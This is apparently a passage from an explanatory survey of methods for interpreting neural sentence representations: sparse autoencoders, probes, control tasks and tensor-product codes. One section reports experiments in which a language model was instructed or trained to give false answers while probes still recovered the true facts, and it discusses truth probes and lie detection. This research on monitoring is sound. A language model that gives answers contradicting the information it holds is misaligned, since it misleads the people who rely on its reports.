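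The sentence gestalt may well have the same bias. St. John and McClelland point out that the combinations of cues in passive sentences are hard to learn, and the network learned them later than regular facts about meaning, such as that the busdriver eats steak. If properties that are complex and learned late also have low variance in the gestalt, a cluster analysis of gestalts could show the kind of event clearly but the roles hardly at all, even if the network answers every question about roles correctly.

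Lampinen and colleagues stress that the dominant, easy property does affect the network's behaviour, and that two networks look similar partly because they compute some of the same things. The bias in variance also shifts which properties a network will use when it learns a further task, according to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the paper that first reported these experiments. Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem either, because most directions in the small network's last hidden layer have no effect on its output.

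Lampinen and colleagues cite homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so every step works correctly but the intermediate results are unreadable without the key. They call this a clean example of van Gelder's functional compositionality. Such computation is usually too slow to be practical, and similar pressures towards efficiency may be one reason trained networks tend to have more readable codes.

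### Sparse autoencoders

Another limitation of principal components is that there can be no more of them than there are units. A network may need to represent many more properties than that. It can do so, in an arrangement researchers call superposition, but only if few of the properties apply at once. For example, suppose three arrows on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart, each stand for one property. If only one property applies, the direction of the activity shows which, but if all three apply equally, the arrows cancel and the activity is the same as when none applies.

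A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such properties from the activity of the first. For an activity pattern x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z contains one number for each feature and is usually much longer than x. The function σ keeps these numbers from being negative and, together with training, keeps most of them at zero. The common TopK version, for example, keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original activity space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its number in z, plus a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Researchers name each feature after training, by looking at the texts that activate it most.

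O'Neill, Wu and Ye (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to text vectors for more than 420,000 computer science and astronomy abstracts. They found interpretable features, including families of features that represent related concepts at different levels of abstraction, and used them to steer the results of semantic searches. Features for single sentences can also be specific. One of the 12,288 features in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) responds to summaries of professional reviews of songs and albums, and another to descriptions of severe storm damage. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

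Many sentence encoders produce the sentence vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens, which limits what any such analysis can recover. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) examine the effects of this averaging. If each token vector is a sum of directions, the sentence vector is a sum of the same directions, each at its average strength. In a ten-token sentence, a direction with strength 0.2 at every token has the same average as one with strength 2 at a single token and 0 at the rest. The average also does not record which token a direction came from. A sentence vector can therefore show who did what to whom only if the token vectors already contain that information, for example as a direction for "teacher as agent".

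Tehenan and colleagues also decomposed the token vectors of an encoder into 64 directions and found that many matched grammatical categories. For one direction, 92 per cent of the words were adjectives modifying a noun, such as "technical" and "major". However, they had trained the decomposition to predict grammatical labels as well as to reconstruct the vectors, so these matches are less surprising.

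### Whether the directions are stable and faithful

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, a second one trained on the same activity should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features between runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activity but not a complete list of what the model uses.

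In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested how often individual features reappear when training is repeated. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature there pointed within about 46 degrees of it, which is a close match in a space with hundreds of dimensions. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the models and the numbers of features differ too much for a direct comparison.

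The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. They also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable.

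Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activity space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. When 20 features all lay in one two-dimensional plane, the autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently in each run. The two-unit example has the same problem, since the mixtures c and d span the same plane as a and b. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

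Stability is a useful check because features can have convincing descriptions even in a network that has learned nothing about language. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features these autoencoders found could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared from run to run.

A stable feature can still be wrong, because the same error might occur in every run. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this with artificial patterns of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct numbers of total and active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance.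 But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

They also compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the most successful partly random version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction.

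| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of recognizing a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline's directions were not entirely random, since 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. With fixed random directions, the share of variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to around 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and propose that any new type of autoencoder should beat the random baselines by a clear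 margin.

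## Probes: classifiers trained to read a sentence vector

A probe starts from a property chosen in advance, such as the tense of the main verb, whereas cluster trees and sparse autoencoders start from a network's activity, and the experimenter then has to work out what the patterns stand for. To build a probe, the experimenter runs many sentences through a trained network, records each sentence's vector, and trains a separate classifier to predict the property from the vector. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the property is decodable.

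### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe is linear. For a sentence vector h, it computes

p = softmax(A h + b)

A is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of biases. The score for each answer is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by that answer's row, plus its bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

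Suppose the vector has only three numbers, h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), and the probe classifies the subject of the sentence as singular or plural. Its trained weights are (2, −1, 0) for singular and (−1, 1, 1) for plural, with both biases at zero. The scores are 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 for singular and −0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.1 for plural. Since e^1.6 is about 4.95 and e^−0.1 about 0.90, the probability of singular is 4.95/5.85, or about 0.85.

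With two possible answers, only the difference between the rows matters, which here is (3, −2, −1). The probe therefore measures how far the vector extends in a single direction, and no individual unit needs to have a plain meaning. In the earlier example, units c and d mixed the agent's sex with the presence of food, but a linear probe could recover the agent's sex exactly as c + d − 0.5.

Like a probe, the read-out network in the Sentence Gestalt model turns a pattern into an answer, but it was trained together with the gestalt and helped to shape it. Training a probe changes only A and b, and the weights of the network under study stay fixed. The Sentence Gestalt model by definition uses the information behind its answers, whereas a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on anything the network under study does.

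A probe can test for properties that no query covers, or that the network's own answers get wrong. For example, it could test whether the story gestalt still contained Andrew's change when the network answered "credit card". The probe would need training stories in which the type of restaurant does not predict the payment, or it could learn the same shortcut as the network.

### Length, word content and word order

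In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested sentence vectors for information about the sentence's length, the words it contains and their order. They compared vectors made by averaging the word vectors with vectors from an autoencoder, in which a recurrent network reads the sentence word by word into a single vector and a second network is trained to reproduce the sentence from it. Both methods learned from a million Wikipedia sentences and produced vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer.

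The length probe sorted sentences into eight ranges, such as 5 to 8 words. Always choosing the most common range would have been 20.1 per cent accurate. With the autoencoder's vectors, the probe was 82 to 87 per cent accurate, given enough dimensions. With the averaged vectors, it was 45 to 65 per cent accurate, which surprised the researchers because an average doesn't obviously preserve the number of words that went into it.

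Their explanation is that if the values in word vectors scatter independently around zero, they partly cancel when averaged, so the magnitude of the average is proportional to 1/√n for n words. The average for a 20-word sentence is then about half the size of that for a 5-word one, and a probe can use this difference. To check that the probe was not just recognizing words typical of long sentences, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, and accuracy fell only slightly.

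For word order, the probe received the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. Its accuracy was 91 per cent with the largest autoencoder vectors and 70 per cent with averages, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, but the probe could still beat guessing because some English words usually come before others, and it had learned these patterns from its training data. When Adi and colleagues withheld the averaged sentence vector and gave the probe only the two word vectors, its accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points. Withholding the autoencoder's vector caused a much larger drop, so that vector did carry information about order.

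They confirmed this by shuffling the words in each sentence. Accuracy on word order then fell to chance for the averages but stayed nearly the same for the autoencoder. Skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences, depended more on normal English. Shuffling reduced its accuracy on length from 82.1 to 68.2 per cent and on word order from 81.1 to 76.5.

### Ten properties of a sentence

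*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to ten properties, with 100,000 training sentences for each. The probes received only the sentence vector. For tense and number, no word carrying the answer appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that "announced" is in the past tense.

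They tested three encoder architectures before and after training on tasks such as translation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of them, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps each unit's highest value.

| Property | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (six ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
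| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
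| Whether a random word is replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

On the tense test, averaged word vectors do almost as well as the trained encoder, although they cannot show which verb is the main one. They score well because in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents which verb is the main one.

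The untrained encoder has random weights but receives ready-made word vectors as input. It detects replaced words as well as the trained encoder does, so we cannot use this score to judge what the encoder learned from translation. Training adds 7 to 10 points on the tests for the sequence of phrases, whether the object is singular or plural, and the order of clauses.

Another encoder, trained to produce grammatical trees, scored 95.1 per cent on whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, although Conneau and colleagues estimated that only 88 per cent of the labels were correct. The same automatic parser had supplied both the labels and the encoder's training trees, so the encoder had learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

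### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

Because a probe is itself trained, experimenters may credit the vector with much that the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input.

They proposed a control to measure this. In one experiment, the probe had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech based on its vector from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so "dog" might be labeled a preposition and "ran" a number. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing one for each word. Selectivity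 is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points and accuracy on random labels by more than 21 points, so much of its high part-of-speech score could come from memorization. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

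*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a problem with the measure. That paper reads properties by prompting the language model instead of fitting a classifier to its vectors. The method scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

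The conflict arises because the representation still affects accuracy when the labels are random. Each label depends only on which word it belongs to, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easier. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on random labels with vectors from ELMo's first layer, but only 65.2 with vectors from the second. The probe was of the same type both times, so the difference must come from the vectors, which means that selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang suggest that easier access to word identity may also explain the first layer's slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech (97.2 against 96.6).

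The control also has to match the shortcut the experimenter suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on states from language models' step-by-step reasoning, to predict whether patching a state (copying it into another computation) would succeed. Patching earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin was 0.284 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good evidence that the probes used more than position.

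### Counting bits instead of errors

Experimenters can also consider how hard the information is to extract. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that they should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because either measure can be misleading on its own. A very large probe can raise its accuracy by memorizing, and the simplest possible probe gives every sentence the same answer, regardless of its vector.

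Elena Voita and Ivan Titov combined the two in 2020 by measuring description length. In their setup, two people have the sentence vectors but only one has the labels, which she wants to send to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch of labels without using the vectors, which takes 1 bit per label if there are two equally common answers. Both people then train the same probe on that batch. She uses its predictions to encode the next batch, in which a label takes −log₂ p bits if the probe gave it probability p. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat this until every label is sent. The description length is the total number of bits she sends.

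Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels and two different encoders:

| Batch | Bits per label, encoder 1 | Bits per label, encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Next 300 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Last 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 210 bits | 390 bits |

The probes do equally well by the last batch, so comparing their final performance would show no difference. The description length shows that the property is much easier to learn from encoder 1. If the vectors contained nothing about the property, the description length would be about 1,000 bits.

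This approach fits earlier findings about small training sets. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the probe's training data raised selectivity for parts of speech with little loss of accuracy, since regularities take fewer examples to learn than a list of random labels. They also report an earlier finding by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman that probes did almost as well on untrained encoders as on trained ones, but did clearly worse on the untrained ones when given less training data. A short description length shows that a probe can easily learn to read a property, not that the network uses it.

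### Properties that could not have helped

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether decodable information has to be useful to the network. They trained encoders on natural language inference, the same task as InferSent, using a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. One version used only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help an encoder tell entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

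For an encoder that averages the states of a recurrent network, the probes' accuracy was as follows.

| Property | Trained on mixed sentences (%) | Trained with the property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The other three encoders produced similarly small differences, with a few in the opposite direction. A researcher who saw only the high score for tense might wrongly conclude that the encoder in the right-hand column relied on tense to judge entailment.

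Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which already reflected tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from about 82 to 61 per cent for the encoder in the table. But accuracy stayed above chance, and again it made little difference whether tense had varied in training.

They also built an artificial task that depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Training does little to remove information that doesn't hurt performance. Encoders with fewer units kept less of this information, probably because they had less room for it.

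A high probe score therefore shows that a probe of that type can recover the property, or something correlated with it, from the vector. With good controls, it can also rule out particular shortcuts. It does not show that the network uses the property. To test that, Ravichander and colleagues recommend changing the representation, and one way to do so is to remove decodable information. Their result doesn't mean that networks usually ignore what probes find, and it matters less to anyone who plans to use the vectors for a new purpose. For example, a search engine that sorts sentences by tense only needs the tense to be recoverable from the vector.

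### Reading who has which property

All these probes predict a single label, such as "past tense". A query to the Sentence Gestalt model recovers a role–filler pair, which also requires matching the filler to its role. The closest modern counterpart is the method in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Given a passage such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", it recovers the propositions LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru) from a language model's activity.

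Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that represents each token by 5,120 numbers at each of 40 layers. Each passage describes two people and gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each, which makes six propositions. The researchers first read the parts of the propositions and then worked out how those parts fit together, instead of training a separate probe for every possible proposition.

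Four probes read the parts, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each value, such as Laos, has its own direction, which is the average activity for that value minus the average over all values of the same kind. At every token, each probe picks the value whose direction best matches the activity, or returns no value if no match exceeds a threshold.

To match each name with its country, Feng and colleagues relied on an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt. The activity for "Alice" is approximately a sum of two vectors, one for the name and one that works like a tag. "Laos" carries a matching tag, while "Bob" and "Peru" share a different one. To find the directions in which these tags lie, they shifted the activity for both names and both countries until the tags were indistinguishable and the model's answers about where Alice lived were no better than chance. They then calculated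 which small changes to the activity for a name and a country, made together, would restore the right answer. The top 50 directions were enough to capture the tags.

Suppose there are only two such directions and they are equally important. Alice's tag is (1, 0), Bob's is (0, 1) and Laos's is (0.9, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives a similarity of 0.9 between Laos and Alice and 0.2 between Laos and Bob, so the method assigns Laos to Alice. It assigns every other country, occupation and food in the same way.

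This part of the method addresses some of Ravichander and colleagues' objection. The experimenters chose the directions by their effect on the model's answers, and swapping the model's activity for two people along these directions also swapped the countries in its answers. There is no such evidence for the probes for individual words.

All the training passages were simple English templates. Feng and colleagues then tested the method on versions that GPT-3.5-turbo had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish, and compared it with asking the model questions. The table shows how often all six propositions were right, followed by the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth divided by the number in either.

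| Test | Asking the model (exact, overlap) | Propositional probes (exact, overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40, 0.78 | 0.26, 0.78 |
| English stories, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 0.04, 0.48 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.68 |

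The method is less reliable on stories than on templates, though finding the words may be a bigger problem than connecting them. On English stories, the separate probes found the right names, foods, countries and occupations 99, 85, 92 and 88 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68 per cent of stories, so even perfect connections could not raise the exact score much above that. The 50 directions are still essential. Replacing them with 50 random directions lowered the overlap on templates to 0.33, the score for finding all six values but assigning half of them to the wrong person, which gives three correct propositions out of nine different ones.

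In the last two rows of the table, the model was made to answer wrongly. When told to answer the opposite, it almost never got all six propositions right and its overlap with the truth fell by about half, but the probes' scores on English stories did not change. After the training to answer wrongly in Spanish, it got no propositions right, yet the probes still recovered much of the truth. In these cases at least, the model still held the information, and the error arose in how it produced the answer. The Story Gestalt model's wrong answers had left open whether the information was missing or the output was at fault. But when a passage described people whose gender went against the stereotype for their occupation, both the model's answers and the probes were biased, although the probes much less so. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects how the model connects people with properties as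 well as how it answers.

The probes cover much less than queries to the Sentence Gestalt model. With three people in a passage, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third, and the directions partly reflected the order in which names and properties appeared. The method also infers the relation from the kind of word it finds. A country always means "lives in", so a passage about someone who had left Italy would produce the wrong proposition. The method could not distinguish "The busdriver kissed the teacher" from "The teacher kissed the busdriver" either, because people fill both roles and the similarity measure is symmetric. It can show that two people are connected but not who did the kissing. Feng and colleagues name role–filler binding as a task for future work.

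*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* raises the more general problem that probes find only what someone has trained them to find. Chalmers would like a "thought log" that also lists propositions nobody expected. Reading the parts separately helps because it can recover combinations absent from the training data, but it would still miss a city or a hobby.

When the model gives a false answer, the probes' output does not show that it believed what they decoded. *still no lie detector for llms* argues that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, and notes that a model's own reports are an unreliable way to answer it. Truth probes do not rely on those reports, but a probe may learn to detect familiarity if the true statements in its training set are also the more familiar ones. A convincing truth probe would have to work on new subjects and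 give consistent results, for example by never labelling both "The teacher ate the soup" and its negation as true. Feng and colleagues' method recovers what a passage describes and does not attempt to detect whether the model accepts it.

### Why a low score proves little

Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode it, or at least not usefully. In practice, experimenters try only a few types of probe, and the property may be present in a form that those probes cannot detect.

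A linear probe can fail to detect a property even when the vector determines it completely. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the property is that exactly one of them is 1. The probe's score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, should be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the scores for the first two add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for the other two. The same sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b works. Something like this may happen with grammar. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on. A simple probe without hidden layers got 89.0 per cent right and one with two hidden layers got 93.9, though some of that gain may again come from memorization.

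Adding a hidden layer does not remove the difficulty. Conneau and colleagues' probes had one, but they identified the target word in only 17.5 per cent of sentences from an autoencoder's vectors, compared with 91.6 per cent from averaged word vectors. The low score is surprising because the autoencoder was trained solely to reproduce the words of the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. Alternatively, the half of the autoencoder that writes out the sentence may predict many of the words from patterns it has learned in the language. Adi and colleagues proposed this after finding that their largest autoencoder reproduced sentences better than a smaller one, even though its vectors contained less information that a probe could use to identify the words present. The low score alone does not show which explanation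 is right.

In current language models, the information may also be somewhere other than the vector being probed. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed two earlier models for the contents of beakers after a series of changes. To read a beaker's final state, its probe used the tokens that had described that beaker at the start of the text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about seven boxes whose contents change, with a separate yes-or-no probe for each of 100 objects. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activity at the final token did not contain a consistent record of the overall state. This is evidence against the model keeping an up-to-date summary of the whole situation in one vector, as the Sentence Gestalt model has to. The model could still work out a box's contents from earlier tokens when a question requires it.

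What counts as "low" accuracy depends on how it is calculated. With three objects in each of the seven boxes, probes that always answer "not present" are correct on 18 of the 21 objects for any given box, or 86 per cent, without using any information from the model.

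## Changing the pattern and watching the answers

A probe can recover a property that has no effect on the network's answers, as Ravichander and colleagues found with verb tense. This can happen because the sentence determines both the network's internal activity and its answer, so the two can vary together even if the activity does not cause the answer. An intervention tests whether it does. The experimenter gives the network the same sentence twice, changes some of the internal activity the second time, and compares the answers. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the change in activity must have caused any change in the answer.

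Suppose two gestalt units both become active when the agent is male, but only the first has connections to the read-out network. A probe could learn to read the agent's sex from either unit, but only setting the first to zero could change the answer to "who is the agent?"

A changed answer shows that the activity affects the answer, but not what the activity represents, since damage to almost any active part of a network makes its answers worse. The evidence is much stronger if the experimenter correctly predicts the new answer, because few changes to the activity would turn "busdriver" into "teacher" and leave every other answer unchanged.

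### Replacing the learned code with an explicit one

One kind of intervention replaces the network's own pattern with a pattern that the experimenter has built from known parts. Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which Fodor and McLaughlin criticized for lacking real constituents, provide a recipe. In the earlier example, John as the agent, (2, 1, 2, 1), and the girl as the patient, (1, 3, −1, −3), added up to (3, 4, 1, −2). In general, the code for a structure is

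T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

where f_i is the vector for a filler, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗, the tensor product, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The roles need different vectors. If "agent" and "patient" were both (1, 1), "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John" would both give (3, 4, 3, 4). Such a code records which items are present but not their roles or their order, so researchers call it a bag of words.

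McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether recurrent networks develop codes of this kind by themselves. Their networks had an encoder, which read up to six digits into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder, which wrote digits out from that vector. The researchers chose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, then fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation that together best approximated the encoder's vectors. They gave these approximations to the original decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often its output was still correct, which they call the substitution accuracy.

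The table gives the results for networks that read and wrote the digits in one direction, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse it | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
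| Sort it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The roles in the "both positions" column combine a digit's place from the left with its place from the right. Sequences of up to six digits have 21 such roles, compared with six for either direction alone. This scheme can reproduce either of the simpler ones by giving several roles the same vector, so its high scores are expected. The large differences between the two single directions are more informative, because those schemes are equally flexible. Having many roles does not guarantee success, since the scheme based on neighbouring digits allows up to 121 and still does badly on copying.

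For sorting, a code that leaves out order works almost as well as the others. McCoy and colleagues infer that this network learned to discard most information about order. The substitution shows only that the decoder does not need this information, which is a slightly weaker claim. The encoder might still keep it, as Ravichander and colleagues' encoders kept the irrelevant letter c.

The decoder influenced the code more than the encoder did. When the researchers combined different types of encoder and decoder, networks whose decoder wrote out a tree developed roles based on positions in a tree, whichever way the encoder read the digits. This fits the Sentence Gestalt model, where errors in the read-out network's answers shape the gestalt. One network that read and wrote in both directions did not fit the hypothesis, since it matched none of the six schemes, but it also copied only 83 per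 cent of sequences correctly.

The results for encoders of ordinary English were much weaker. A bag of words reproduced InferSent's vectors with an error of 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the error for random vectors, and the best structured scheme reduced this to 0.16. These encoders have no decoder that writes the sentence out, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and checked whether the classifiers made the same decisions about the artificial ones. Structured roles made no clear difference on three of the four tasks, but they helped some encoders on the fourth, natural language inference. For SPINN, which builds its vector by following a sentence's grammatical tree, agreement rose from 58 per cent with a bag of words to 76 per cent with tree positions.

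Analogies between sentences revealed a little more structure. If a code records each word's position from the left, the vector for "I see now" minus the vector for "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both leave only "now" in third position. If it records positions from the right, the differences should not match. On these tests, none of the four encoders behaved like a bag of words. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the vectors contain a bag of words plus incomplete information about structure, which would also explain why InferSent relied heavily on heuristics about individual words.

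### Editing one constituent

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, tested whether a decoder treats the parts of a vector separately. They changed one part at a time, because replacing the whole vector does not show this. Their network turned commands in SCAN, an artificial language, into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. The network encoded each command as 100 numbers and got 98.47 per cent of the test commands right.

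None of the hand-designed role schemes worked well here. The best, based on neighbouring words, reached a substitution accuracy of 44 per cent. The researchers therefore trained a second network to choose the roles as well as the vectors, with up to 50 roles available. This raised the accuracy to 94.83 per cent. In that version, a word could have a blend of roles. When they assigned each word a single role and fitted the vectors again, the accuracy was still 92.44 per cent.

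The learned roles were readable. One occurs only with the word "and", and another only in commands that contain "after", so the decoder can use them to determine how many subcommands there are and in what order to carry them out. The last word of a subcommand has its own role, which makes sense because "twice" or "thrice" appears there. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these rules predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of test commands.

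To replace "opposite" with "around", they took the encoder's vector h and calculated

h′ = h − W(f_opposite ⊗ r) + W(f_around ⊗ r)

where r is the role of the replaced word and W is the learned linear transformation. If we leave out W, the same step turns "John loves the girl" into "Bill loves the girl". With (0, 1) as Bill's vector, subtract (2, 1, 2, 1) from (3, 4, 1, −2) and add (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives (1, 4, −1, −2).

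The decoder produced the predicted output with high accuracy, even after several replacements in a row. This is good evidence that the network uses role–filler pairs, because the researchers worked out each edit from their description of the code and knew in advance what the decoder should produce. The result is also close to the imagined case in which one fixed change turns "busdriver" into "teacher" in every sentence. However, the researchers only exchanged words that could grammatically replace each other, and they left "and" and "after" alone because changing either would alter many of the other roles. When an exchange changed another word's role, they updated that role too. The edits therefore show how the network fills a given structure, but are weaker evidence of how it represents the structure itself.

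SCAN also follows strict rules throughout, unlike English. Soulos and colleagues applied their method to the four sentence encoders that McCoy and colleagues had studied. For InferSent, the learned roles reduced the error by only about 7 per cent compared with a bag of words. They reported no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders. They did not test transformers, because the method needs a single vector for each sentence.

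### Building the structure in

Researchers can also make a network use tensor products, instead of looking for them in a trained one. *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) does this in one layer of a system that finds the answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. For each word, the layer selects one of 100 symbols and one of 20 roles. Each symbol and role has a learned vector of 10 numbers, and the layer passes on the tensor product of the two selected vectors. The designers chose this format but did not assign meanings to the symbols or roles.

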